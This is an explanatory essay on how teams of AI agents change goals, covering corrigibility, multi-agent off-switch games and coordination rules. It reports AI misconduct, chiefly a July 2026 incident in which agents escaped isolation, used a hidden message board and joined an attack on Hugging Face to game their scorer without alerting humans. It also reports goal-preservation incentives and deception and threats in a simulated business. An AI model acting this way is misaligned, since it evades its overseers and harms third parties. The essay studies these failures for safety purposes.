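With GPT-5.6-sol, the coordinator outperformed the team by 36 percentage points when the facts were scattered, but by only 4 when each patient gave them all in one call. Most of that team's trouble therefore came from divided information. With Opus 5, putting the facts together barely helped, narrowing the gap from 14 points to 12. The Opus 5 agents did much better once their instructions told them exactly when to move another patient's appointment, which suggests they had been unsure how to weigh one patient's needs against another's.

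## Should each agent keep its own goal or follow the group?

Two simple rules would stop agents from changing their goals independently. Each agent could keep its original goal, or it could follow the group. Either rule makes an agent easier for its teammates to predict. But an agent that never changes its goal will keep pursuing a goal its owner has replaced, and agents that follow one another can abandon the owner's goal together while staying well coordinated. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents did something close to this in July 2026.

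### Bold and cautious agents

How firmly an agent should stick to its plan depends partly on how fast its environment changes. Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, tested this in a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid where an agent scores points by filling holes that appear and disappear. Their bold agents finished the current plan before considering another, while their cautious agents reconsidered at every opportunity.

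The bold agents did better in slowly changing worlds because the cautious ones wasted time confirming plans that were still good. When the world changed quickly, the cautious agents did better because they noticed when a hole had gone or a better one had appeared.

In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack repeated the experiment in a richer Tileworld, where the agent also had to refuel and build stockpiles. She tested 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 runs of each combination. The most committed agent outscored the least committed one on average at every rate, though the difference was not statistically significant at the slowest and fastest rates.

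The benefit of commitment first grew as the world sped up, because the agent had more options to consider and less time to consider them. At higher speeds it shrank, because a committed agent missed more opportunities, but it never became negative. Pollack's committed agents ignored options that clashed with their current plans unless an option looked important enough to trigger an override.

These agents worked alone and always had the same overall aim of scoring points, so the results are closer to replanning than to goal revision. In a team, an agent also has to consider teammates that have planned around it. Suppose the warehouse picker takes one minute to reconsider which orders to work on, and has a 20% chance of finding a choice that saves ten minutes. Working alone, it saves an average of one minute each time it reconsiders. If every switch also delays the packer and the shipper by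 three minutes each, the team loses an average of 0.2 minutes instead. The picker should therefore be more cautious about reconsidering in this team than when working alone.

But missing an important change also does more harm when an agent has teammates. If a customer has cancelled an order and the picker doesn't check, the packer and shipper will waste time on it too. An agent that others rely on should therefore ignore small improvements, but not news that its goal no longer applies.

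### Would an agent protect its own goal?

Designers might not need to make an agent's goal rigid, because a capable agent may try to protect that goal anyway. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) cites Steve Omohundro's 2008 argument that self-preservation is a useful sub-goal for agents with most kinds of goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a similar argument about preserving goals. An agent judges its options by its current goal, including the option of changing that goal, and the goal is less likely to be achieved if the agent stops pursuing it.

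Suppose the owner wants to raise the picker's weight on speed from 0.5 to 0.6, which would make it work fast instead of carefully. By its present weights, working carefully scores 7.5 and working fast scores 7.0, so the picker has a reason to avoid the change. After the change, it would have a reason not to change back.

This reasoning applies only to agents that can foresee the effects of a new goal and act to prevent the change. Today's language-model agents don't reliably protect their goals. Several models drifted from theirs while managing a simulated fund.

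Richard Ngo's essay *Coalitional agency* objects that an agent can preserve a goal only if it keeps thinking in the same concepts. His example is a medieval believer who wants above all to get their soul into heaven, then learns that souls, heaven and hell don't exist. The believer could drop the goal or adapt it, perhaps by trying to avoid torture while alive. Keeping the original goal would mean basing every decision on increasingly convoluted ideas about what would matter if God did exist.

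Ngo still expects agents to be somewhat conservative about their goals. He suggests thinking of an agent's goals as parties that bargain over how the agent develops, but he calls this idea speculative and vague.

*The alignment stability problem* raises the related concern that agents which keep learning after deployment may come to understand their goals differently without deciding to change them. For example, the picker might learn that toughened glass rarely breaks and start putting tumblers in with the frying pans. It would still have the goal of keeping fragile items apart, but the packer would be just as unprepared as if that goal had changed. Fixing an agent's goal therefore doesn't guarantee that its behaviour will stay predictable.

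### When a fixed goal needs correcting

An agent that protects its goal will do so even when the goal is mistaken, which matters during training, when the agent may have learned only part of what its developers intended. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) warns that such an agent may interfere with attempts to update its goal or hide information from the people making the updates. In a team, one agent could then keep pursuing the old objective while all the others adopt the owner's new one.

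An agent is corrigible if it is ready to let the people responsible for it correct, redirect or stop it. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes an influential definition by Soares and colleagues, in which a corrigible system cooperates with correction "despite default incentives for rational agents to resist".

Those incentives can reverse if the agent is unsure whether its goal is right. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' off-switch game, an agent can act, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide. Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10 to both of them, and only the person knows which. Acting is worth 0 on average, the same as switching off. Waiting is worth 5 on average if the person always allows the good action and stops the bad one.

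Waiting is less attractive if the person makes mistakes. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, calculate how uncertain an agent must then be to wait. Suppose its beliefs about the action's value follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and β measures how error-prone the person is. The agent waits if μ is between −σ²/(2β) and σ²/(2β). If σ and β are both 1, it waits when it expects the action to be worth 0.48 but goes ahead when it expects 0.6.

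*The Veto Variable* (2026) reviews other limits on this result. An agent that can get the same information elsewhere may prefer to disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. It may also refuse to defer if it starts with mistaken beliefs about the person's values or judgement. Because people sometimes give poor instructions, an agent that understands what they want can serve them better than one that always obeys.

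### Two agents that would each wait alone

A group of agents may bypass its overseer even if each agent would have waited for the overseer's decision when acting alone. Agrawal and colleagues give the example of a company with two advertising campaigns, each run by a different agent. Each agent can launch its campaign, scrap it or wait for the marketing manager's decision. The manager knows how profitable each campaign would be but sometimes chooses badly.

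Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 if it runs alone, and the other's −0.48. If both run, the company splits its budget, so the result is 40% of the first campaign's value plus 60% of the second's. The table shows the profit each agent expects for the company, with agent 1's estimate first.

| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 scraps its campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
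| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 scraps its campaign | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If the other agent scraps its campaign, each agent prefers to wait (0.49 instead of 0.48). But if both wait, agent 1 would do slightly better by launching (0.41 instead of 0.39). Once it launches, agent 2 also prefers to launch (0.10 instead of 0.03). Agent 1 would not go back to waiting, because that would lower its estimate from −0.10 to −0.18. Both agents launching is the only Nash equilibrium in which neither chooses at random, even though both expect a better result if they both wait.

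Each agent launches because waiting would let the manager run only the other campaign, which that agent expects to lose money. Both agents want the company to profit and disagree only about which campaign is good. Shared goals and individual corrigibility are therefore not enough to keep a group under its overseer's control.

Agrawal and colleagues prove that, for any number of agents, the problem disappears if the value of running all the campaigns together is exactly the sum of their separate values. The other campaigns then add the same amount to each of an agent's options, so they don't affect its choice. But even a small departure from an exact sum can change that choice. Suppose an agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.4, and running it alongside one other campaign is worth 0.15 more than the sum of their separate values. If the other agent runs its campaign, the first expects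 to add 0.55, which is above the threshold of 0.5, so it no longer waits.

Agrawal and colleagues also describe two countries whose AI systems detect the same cyber threat. Each gets a payoff of 6 if both wait for human approval and 3 if both act immediately. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. Both waiting is an equilibrium, but so is both acting, because neither would want to be the only one waiting. The group counts as incorrigible because the definition of corrigibility requires agents to prefer waiting in every equilibrium. The systems might still both wait if each expects the other to.

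The main model has two agents and one overseer. The agents know each other's beliefs, which never change. They choose simultaneously and can't communicate. Communication might let them agree to wait, but it might also let them mislead each other. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) had already studied some narrower cases, including one in which the defender has to be corrigible but the attacker doesn't.

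The model covers actions rather than goal changes, but similar reasoning could apply to requests for a new goal. The picker might want its goal to give more weight to speed, the packer might want more weight on care, and each might be willing to ask the owner first. But if each worries that the owner will approve only the other's request, each has a reason to change its goal without asking.

### Why OpenAI's agents joined an attack

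Instead of fixing their goals, agents could follow their teammates. The July 2026 incident shows how this can go wrong. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test and intended to keep them isolated. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages on an unsanctioned board. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. (METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.)

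Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to complete in the required way. They joined the attack to try to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could get it to pass them anyway. METR used AI to classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
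| Solutions to the task, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring whatever they might find | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to test | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

An agent could have several reasons for joining the attack, and METR did not have time to check the classifications of these reasons in detail. The classifications suggest that most agents joined hoping to pass their own tests, and that fewer were following assignments or trying to help. But agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them, and hoped to find something useful to share with the board.

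Agents also used what other agents were doing as an excuse. One agent recognised that the attack was outside the intended scope of its task, but noted that the task was impossible and added, "peers doing it. We should continue." Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined it, though some may have taken part only briefly.

METR describes one agent that refused to join because it considered the activity malicious. Agents rarely thought about alerting a human, and none did. Some thought it wasn't their job or saw no easy way to do it, and others reported problems to the message board as if it were a suitable authority.

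Agents could also restrain each other. One agent considered emailing a researcher to ask for access to private data, but first asked the board for consent. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating a person to get access), and the first agent dropped it. Following the group prevented a harmful act here, but only because a peer happened to object.

For most agents, joining the attack was a new way to pursue the old goal of passing a test, so it was closer to replanning than to goal revision. Other agents risked their own chances for the group by volunteering for experiments that could ruin their tasks but might give others useful information. One reasoned, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." Some volunteers thought they had little chance of passing, so they may not have been giving up much.

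Causes other than peer influence may have contributed. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an analysis for the Cooperative AI Foundation, points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The agents that found it may therefore have been unusually willing to join. OpenAI had also turned off monitoring and used models that were less likely to refuse cybersecurity requests.

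Training may have made the agents more deferential. OpenAI believes that training agents to work under an orchestrator that assigns them tasks played an important part. METR's investigators did not test this explanation. They spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on often unreliable AI tools to analyse more than a thousand long transcripts.

### Changing together

The agents on the message board coordinated fairly well. They divided up the work, asked one another to hold off on risky steps and usually respected those requests, although some gave peers too little time to object or interfered with each other's work. Kaminka and Tambe's monitoring method, which looks for teammates following different plans, would have detected few problems among the hundreds of agents that had joined the same attack. The problem was that their shared project went beyond the limits of the task OpenAI set.

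Whether following the group helps depends on whom the agents follow and whether they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose three agents each have an independent 10% chance of adopting a wrong goal. If they ignore one another, all three keep the right goal 73% of the time. If each then switches to the majority's goal, all three end up with the right one 97% of the time. But if they run on the same model and always make the same mistake at once, the majority can't correct it, and the whole team is wrong 10% of the time.

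Following whichever agent moves first can be much worse. If each of 700 agents has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of starting something harmful, and all the others follow, the whole group has a 50% chance of doing it. In the July incident, participation among agents on the board rose from about 20% to more than 90% after one agent reported a breakthrough. This resembles following a leader, but the reported breakthrough was also new evidence that the attack might succeed.

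Anderson argues that copies of a model are likely to go wrong together, even if they behave well in most situations. An idea might spread from agent to agent, or something in their environment, such as a file they all read, might affect them all at once. Developers should therefore be wary of using one copy of a model to monitor another, because a message that makes one fail may make the other fail in the same way.

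Research on how goals spread between agents is still early. Anderson reports that Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) studied the spread of misaligned ideas and found that the risk is currently easy to reduce. He suggests this may be partly because ideas that would spread in a real group are hard to simulate. Weckbecker and colleagues (2026) studied how agents influence each other less visibly, through subliminal associations. Anderson expects this influence to be much harder to filter or monitor than openly stated ideas. Agents can also inherit drift from a predecessor's history, as in the tests with the simulated fund.

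A group can also behave worse than its members would alone. Anderson cites Shen and colleagues (2026), who found that organisations of AI agents often behaved more unethically than a single agent using the same model. Similarly, in Krishnan's simulated company, five agents lost track of the cause of an outage but a single agent did not. Dividing up the work can also hide its consequences from each agent, so neither result shows that the agents' goals had changed.

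Anderson further argues that groups acting outside their developers' control will tend to have more ambitious goals than their members started with. An agent with an ambitious goal is more likely to need help, so it has more reason to recruit others. If some agents in a group occasionally acquire new goals, the agents with the most ambitious goals will try hardest to spread them. If developers or accidents keep breaking up such groups, the ones that survive will tend to be the most persistent.

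These arguments are speculative, particularly the one about goals becoming more ambitious within a group. The July incident gives them mixed support. Agents sought each other out mainly after getting stuck, and they set up a message board again after OpenAI cleared an earlier one. But the group kept to the fairly modest goal of beating a test. An agent that tries harder to spread its goal may also fail to persuade anyone, and it is unclear whether ambitious goals spread more easily than others once agents try to spread them.

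Developers could train agents to resist pressure from their peers, but this might bring back the problem with fixed goals. Anderson warns that such agents may become more attached to their current goals and harder for people to correct. The training can also have other side effects. When Anthropic trained Claude to withstand hostile agents, Claude began to lie, form illegal cartels and threaten rivals in a simulated vending business. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to the combination of this training and separate training on business tasks. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left both out of Opus 4.8's training.

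## What would agents need in order to change goals together?

Agents that neither keep their goals fixed nor copy one another's need a procedure for changing goals as a group. Logic can show what a compatible result would look like and why a team can miss it even if every member reasons perfectly.

### Two equally good repairs

*Rational Revision of Group Intentions* (Motamed, Alechina and colleagues, 2026) studies how to revise intentions that belong to overlapping groups. For example, Alice and Bob can each have their own intention and have a third as a pair. Changing one may make the others impossible, so a revision has to cover the whole set.

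In their example, Alice and Bob are finishing an article. They need a proof and an introduction before they can hold a final discussion, which completes the article.

| Alice intends to | Bob intends to | Both intend to | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the proof | Write the introduction | Finish the paper | Strong |
| Write the proof | Write the introduction, then discuss the paper | Finish the paper | Weak only |
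| Write the introduction | Write the introduction | Finish the paper | None |

A set of intentions is weakly coherent if some combination of everyone's actions would fulfil all of them. It is strongly coherent if, in some such combination, each group's actions are enough to fulfil that group's intentions whatever everyone else does. In the second row, Bob can't make the discussion happen unless Alice writes the proof, and in the third, nobody writes it. Much ordinary teamwork is only weakly coherent, since a packer can't pack orders that the picker hasn't brought.

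When an agent adopts new intentions, a rational revision must satisfy them and keep all the old ones if they are compatible with the new. It must also produce a coherent set whenever the new intentions are coherent. Motamed and colleagues prove that a method follows these rules, and a few more technical ones, exactly when it changes the old intentions as little as possible. Such a method ranks the possible combinations of actions by how close they come to fulfilling the old intentions, then picks the closest of those that fulfil the new ones.

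Sometimes several combinations tie for closest. Suppose two agents both intend to do *x*, and an order arrives that exactly one of them must do it. The team can drop either agent's intention. Neither repair is better, so the method returns both.

In the warehouse, suppose *x* is checking an order for broken glass, and the picker and the packer each revise the team's intentions alone. If they choose different revisions, either both check the glass or nobody does, even though each revision is rational.

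The agents therefore need a shared way of choosing as well as sound reasoning. Motamed and colleagues allow repairs to be ranked, such as by keeping as many groups' intentions as possible or by disturbing a core group only as a last resort. Their condition forbids a method from accepting a lower-ranked repair while rejecting a higher-ranked one, but the method may still accept both. A team that has to act needs a stricter rule that leaves only one repair. For example, the rule could assign the check to whichever agent handles the order last.

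The theory has two limitations as an account of goal revision. Like joint intentions theory, it can't represent a small change in priority weight. The method also revises everyone's intentions at once, as if somebody could see them all.

### Public commitments and private goals

Agents can coordinate without seeing one another's goals if they make promises in public. *A Coupled Operational Semantics for Goals and Commitments* (Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith, 2019) distinguishes goals, which are private to one agent, from social commitments, in which one agent promises another to bring about an outcome if a condition is met. For example, the packer might promise the shipper that an order will be ready by four o'clock if the shipper holds the van.

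The packer can end this commitment by cancelling it before the shipper holds the van, but cancelling after that violates it. The shipper can also release the packer from the commitment. The packer can therefore still change its goals, and both agents can tell whether doing so violates the commitment.

Telang and colleagues add rules that tie each agent's goals to its commitments. An agent that can't achieve a goal alone offers a commitment to an agent that can help. If the first agent suspends the goal, it also suspends the offer, so the helper can work on something else. If it drops the goal, it cancels any commitment that served no other goal, and the helper drops whatever it was doing only because of that commitment. Once the packer no longer needs the van, the shipper learns that it can leave.

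Telang and colleagues prove that when related goals and commitments don't match, agents following these rules will always reach a state in which they do. The proof assumes that no goal or commitment switches back and forth forever, and that agents eventually act on all of them. It also assumes that messages arrive immediately, so that both sides always have the same record, which real teams can't count on. The theorem doesn't limit how long reaching a match can take. Goals and commitments also match when both agents have given up, so a match isn't necessarily a success. Telang and colleagues point out that success can't be guaranteed in general while agents are free to abandon their goals.

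Public commitments can still make small changes in how an agent weighs its goals less dangerous. If the picker has promised to work at a particular pace, its teammates only need to know whether it is keeping that promise, not how much weight it puts on speed.

### What a team would have to arrange

These theories take for granted that agents know which instructions count and what the words in them mean. A working team has to arrange this for itself. Together with the experiments on language-model agents, the theories suggest seven requirements:

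1. a current objective that every agent can identify
2. a known right to change it
3. notice and adoption of a change before further work
4. constraints that survive the change
5. a shared priority order or tie-break
6. a limit on how many agents revise their goals at once
7. a way to bring disputes to a person

None of the experiments described so far tests all seven together, but there is some evidence or argument for each.

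### Identifying the objective and who may change it

Writing the objective down gives agents something to check, but the record can go out of date. In *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026) studied two research teams and their own team at Microsoft Research. Their own team kept its goals in files that its agents consulted first, but the files often stayed the same while people developed their ideas in meetings. The files were stored with 186 meeting transcripts, and team members found it hard to tell what information their agents were using.

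Lindley and colleagues recommend showing whether a goal is still current, who accepts it and why the team chose it. Keeping this information up to date and reading it takes work, so they suggest rechecking it mainly before actions that would be hard to undo or would spread a mistake. Their evidence comes from small qualitative studies, and they have not yet tested the framework on new work.

A shared record can also be wrong. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for an Australian government department, describes "shared-understanding drift". This happens when agents adapt to one another until their common terms and records no longer match the facts or the task they were given.

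Their example comes from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents running on several companies' models share a workspace. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a similar name, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for the list, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist.

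Reid and colleagues recommend labelling where each shared record came from and periodically checking important facts against an outside source. For an objective, the natural source is the person entitled to set it. Using different models is less dependable, since the AI Village team already used different models and this did not prevent its problems.

Agents also have to know who that person is. In Kim and colleagues' simulation, teams that trusted every notice adopted false goals. Checking the sender once may not be enough, because authority can change during a task. Reid and colleagues describe an agent that a company allows to spend up to $20,000 on servers. During several days of negotiation, the company realises it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit, and the company has to use the marketplace's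 dispute process.

Checking again before each important action would prevent this, but it would add some delay and make the team dependent on the system that records permissions. A valid permission also shows only that the sender may give the instruction, so the agent can still misunderstand the instruction itself.

### Moving from the old goal to the new one

The main evidence for notifying teammates before doing further work comes from simulations by Kim and colleagues, in which teams needed agents both to adopt a new goal and to pass it on. But messages take time and may get lost.

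An agent also has to work out which teammates a change affects. *Agentifying Agentic AI* (Dignum and Dignum, 2025) describes one agent booking a flight and another booking a hotel for the same trip. If there is no flight home on the planned day, the first agent may extend the stay. The second then has to book another night, possibly at a different hotel, and the traveller may have to approve both changes. This example is replanning rather than a goal change, but the same adjustments would be needed if the traveller decided to stay longer.

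Even a notice that reaches everyone may mean different things to different agents. Reid and colleagues warn that agents from separate organisations can use the same field, such as "deadline", in different senses. A warehouse might use it for the time an order leaves, and a courier for the time it arrives. Both agents could then agree to "meet the deadline" but pursue different goals.

A common vocabulary reduces this risk, although agents using the same message format can still interpret its fields differently. Reid and colleagues also suggest that both agents state the terms they are accepting before a deal becomes binding, and that a waiting period follow in which people can step in. This is useful for a large purchase but would be too slow for handing over a box.

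A change of goal should also leave unrelated rules in place. In Motamed and colleagues' logic, constraints are separate from intentions, so revising an intention can't remove a constraint. A team could likewise keep its goals and limits in separate lists. The owner could then put speed first without also permitting the picker to block a fire exit.

Somebody has to maintain the list of limits, and agents may stop following any limit that nobody wrote down. Some rules are also hard to classify. "Keep fragile items apart" could be a lasting limit or just a way to serve the old goal, and an agent may not be able to tell which unless the record gives the reason for the rule.

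Rules may need exceptions too. Dignum and Dignum point out that most people accept a driver speeding to get a woman in labour to hospital. Agents that never make exceptions will sometimes do harm, but if each agent decides for itself when to make one, its teammates may not be able to predict what it will do.

### Choosing one answer and taking turns

A shared priority order solves the problem of the two equally good repairs, and a similar order improved results when Paliskara and Namchittai's agents competed for testing time. The order can be arbitrary. If either agent could do the job, letting the one with the lower number keep it works as well as a long discussion.

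A fixed order can favour the same user every time, and the people who write it can't foresee every conflict. It can also fail if agents disagree about who is on the team. For example, agent 1 may be first in the order but have gone offline. If only agent 2 knows, it will do the job, even though agent 3 still expects agent 1 to do it. If only agent 3 knows, it will leave the job to agent 2, agent 2 will leave it to agent 1, and no one will do it.

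Agents could vote instead, but they may try to manipulate the result. In Dignum and Dignum's example of scheduling a meeting, an agent offers only its favourite time so that the others have to accept it. The organisers could require a minimum number of options and hide the votes until everyone has voted. Each added rule makes the procedure fairer, but all agents must know and follow it.

The simple models support limiting how many agents change goals at once, because taking turns stopped two agents from endlessly swapping tasks. Reid and colleagues describe a similar danger in markets, where thousands of buyers' agents might all move to the cheapest seller, which then raises its price, so they all move again. To slow such swings, Reid and colleagues suggest a compulsory delay between an agent's decision and its purchase.

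Taking turns also makes agents wait. If ten agents each need five minutes to revise their goals and settle into new plans, the last one can't start for 45 minutes, and it may spend that time on outdated work. Some improvements also require two agents to change goals at the same time, which a strict limit of one would prevent. The limit therefore suits changes that agents propose themselves, but an owner's order to stop work should reach every agent at once.

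### Bringing in a person

Rules about taking turns can't settle disputes over what the users want. When Anthropic's agents had incompatible instructions about the same program, the ones that stopped and asked for a human left the choice with their users. For agents from different companies, Reid and colleagues recommend agreeing in advance on who will interpret a disputed term. Otherwise each company can insist its own agent acted correctly.

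The main drawback is the demand on people's attention. If 100 agents each raise one dispute an hour and a person needs three minutes for each, the company needs five people who do nothing else. Reid and colleagues warn that overloaded reviewers start to approve requests by reflex. They suggest setting a maximum workload, pausing less important agents when reviewers reach it, and inserting known errors to check whether reviewers notice them.

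Agents may act without asking anyone, even when they have someone to ask. None of the agents in the July 2026 attack alerted a human. Agrawal and colleagues showed that two agents may each act without approval to avoid being the only one waiting. A team may therefore have to block some actions until a person decides, and accept that work will stop if nobody is available.

### A central coordinator or an agreement among agents?

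A coordinator could meet several of these requirements by storing the current objective, choosing between equally good repairs and deciding which agent changes next. Motamed and colleagues' method suits a coordinator well because it needs every agent's intentions as input.

But the coordinator would need information that some users may not want to share, and any mistake or drift in its goals would affect the whole team. It could also become a bottleneck. These problems are a reason to let agents decide more for themselves, under shared rules.

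Dignum and Dignum illustrate this with trucks that bid for parcels. Each truck's agent works out what a delivery would cost, given its position and planned route, and the lowest bid wins. Trucks can join or leave, and each can have its own objectives. A designer can also change the goal of the whole system, for example to shorten the average delivery time or use less fuel. The bidding is decentralised, but someone must set the auction's rules, so this mixes the two approaches.

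They argue more broadly that language-model agents need more of the structure that earlier researchers gave to agents, including explicit goals, commitments and roles. They also want agents to use message types with fixed meanings. Suppose you want to avoid a guest, so your agent asks the host's agent when the guest will arrive. You would want the host's agent to answer from what it already knows, without asking the guest on your behalf. Using one message type to ask what an agent knows and another to ask it to find out would prevent this mistake.

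Dignum and Dignum suggest starting with a traditional agent and using language models for specific parts of its work. The agent could then check the results against an explicit goal. This would help because a team can't easily coordinate changes to goals that aren't written down. However, they present no experiment, and they acknowledge that traditional agents may lack the knowledge to act in situations their designers didn't foresee. Explicit goals also need a process that keeps them current, as Lindley and colleagues found with their own files.

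Neither arrangement was always better in the experiments. Coordinators often did better than Paliskara and Namchittai's teams of agents with one user each, but clinic teams given clear instructions scored higher than coordinators without them. For agents with a single owner, it would be reasonable to set the objective and the tie-breaks centrally and let each agent replan its own work.

The choice is narrower when agents have different owners. Reid and colleagues distinguish three situations. In the simplest, one organisation governs every agent and can impose all seven requirements. In the second, several organisations share an environment under agreed rules, but each can inspect and correct only its own agents. The third is an open environment, such as much of the internet, with no central authority.

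A team can move between these situations without noticing. If the warehouse hires a courier company that uses its own agents, the warehouse owner can no longer change every agent's goal. The two companies would need to agree in a contract who may change a delivery, what the terms mean and when a change becomes binding. They could appoint a joint coordinator, but only with powers that both had agreed to. In an open environment, agents might not even have a reliable way to identify each other's owners, and they would need one before they could agree on a shared objective.

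Reid and colleagues' framework helps identify who can apply a remedy. It brings together existing research, cases and proposed controls, but doesn't test how well those controls would work together.

### Measuring disagreement across a population

An owner with hundreds of agents can't discuss every change with each of them, so a measure of how far their goals have moved apart could be useful. *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) defines misalignment as the probability that two agents chosen at random from a population, which can include people as well as AI agents, have incompatible goals. A partial conflict between goals has a value between 0 and 1.

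They score each area of activity separately, multiplying each pair's conflict by the geometric mean of the two agents' priority weights. In an example with invented weights and conflicts for a customer, a shop and the shop's recommendation system, the score is 0.09 for groceries, where all three benefit from a quick and convenient order. It is 0.42 for household goods, where the customer wants to avoid impulse purchases and the recommendation system tries to increase spending.

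If all weights are 1 and there are only two goals, which exclude each other, the score is 2*ab*/(*n*(*n* − 1)), where *a* agents hold one goal, *b* hold the other, and *n* is the total. The following table shows the scores for a warehouse with ten agents, first on their own and then with an owner who wants care to come first.

| Agents' goals | Score for the agents alone | Score including the owner |
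|---|---|---|
| Ten for care | 0 | 0 |
| Five for speed, five for care | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Ten for speed | 0 | 0.18 |

The score for the agents alone is the same whether the team serves the owner or has unanimously abandoned the owner's goal. Including the owner helps, but a team in which nobody serves the owner still scores much better than one in which half the agents do, because the basic formula counts the owner as just one member of the population. Kierans and colleagues discuss ways to relax the assumption that every agent is equally likely to be chosen. An owner could also look separately at its own conflicts with each agent.

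Low weights can also hide a problem. If the packer stops caring about breakages, its disagreement with the owner counts for less, even though the owner has more reason to worry. The measure also requires knowing the agents' goals, and Kierans and colleagues leave open how to learn them. Repeated measurements might show that a population is splitting into groups, but they would not detect a change that all the agents made together.

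### Agreeing with each other and serving people

*The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (Carichon, Khandelwal et al., 2025) distinguishes three meanings of alignment. It can mean that agents have compatible objectives, that they respect general human values, or that they follow the preferences of particular users. Success in one doesn't ensure success in the others.

In one example, agents representing a charity, two governments and a transport company deliver medical aid after an earthquake. All of them want the aid to arrive, but the charity wants it to go where the need is greatest, each government wants its own citizens helped first, and the company wants to keep costs down. The agents might quickly agree on a cheap plan that favours the more powerful government. They would be well coordinated, but people in greater need would wait longer.

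Carichon and colleagues argue that nobody can settle alignment once and for all, because agents adapt to one another, people's preferences develop, and a group may conform to its dominant member. They want researchers to treat alignment as a continuing social process and to test it in groups. Their position paper reports no experiments, and its ideal of respecting everyone's objectives, preferences and values may be impossible to meet when those conflict. They accept that there may be no ideal solution and suggest choosing, by explicit criteria, among plans that can't be improved for one party without making another worse off.

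A continuing process also makes coordination harder, because agents can't plan around an objective that anyone may reopen at any time. The warehouse owner could use customers' complaints to review the objective every week, and change it sooner only for a serious problem. Between reviews, the picker could propose a faster pace but would keep to 60 items an hour until the owner and the packer agreed.
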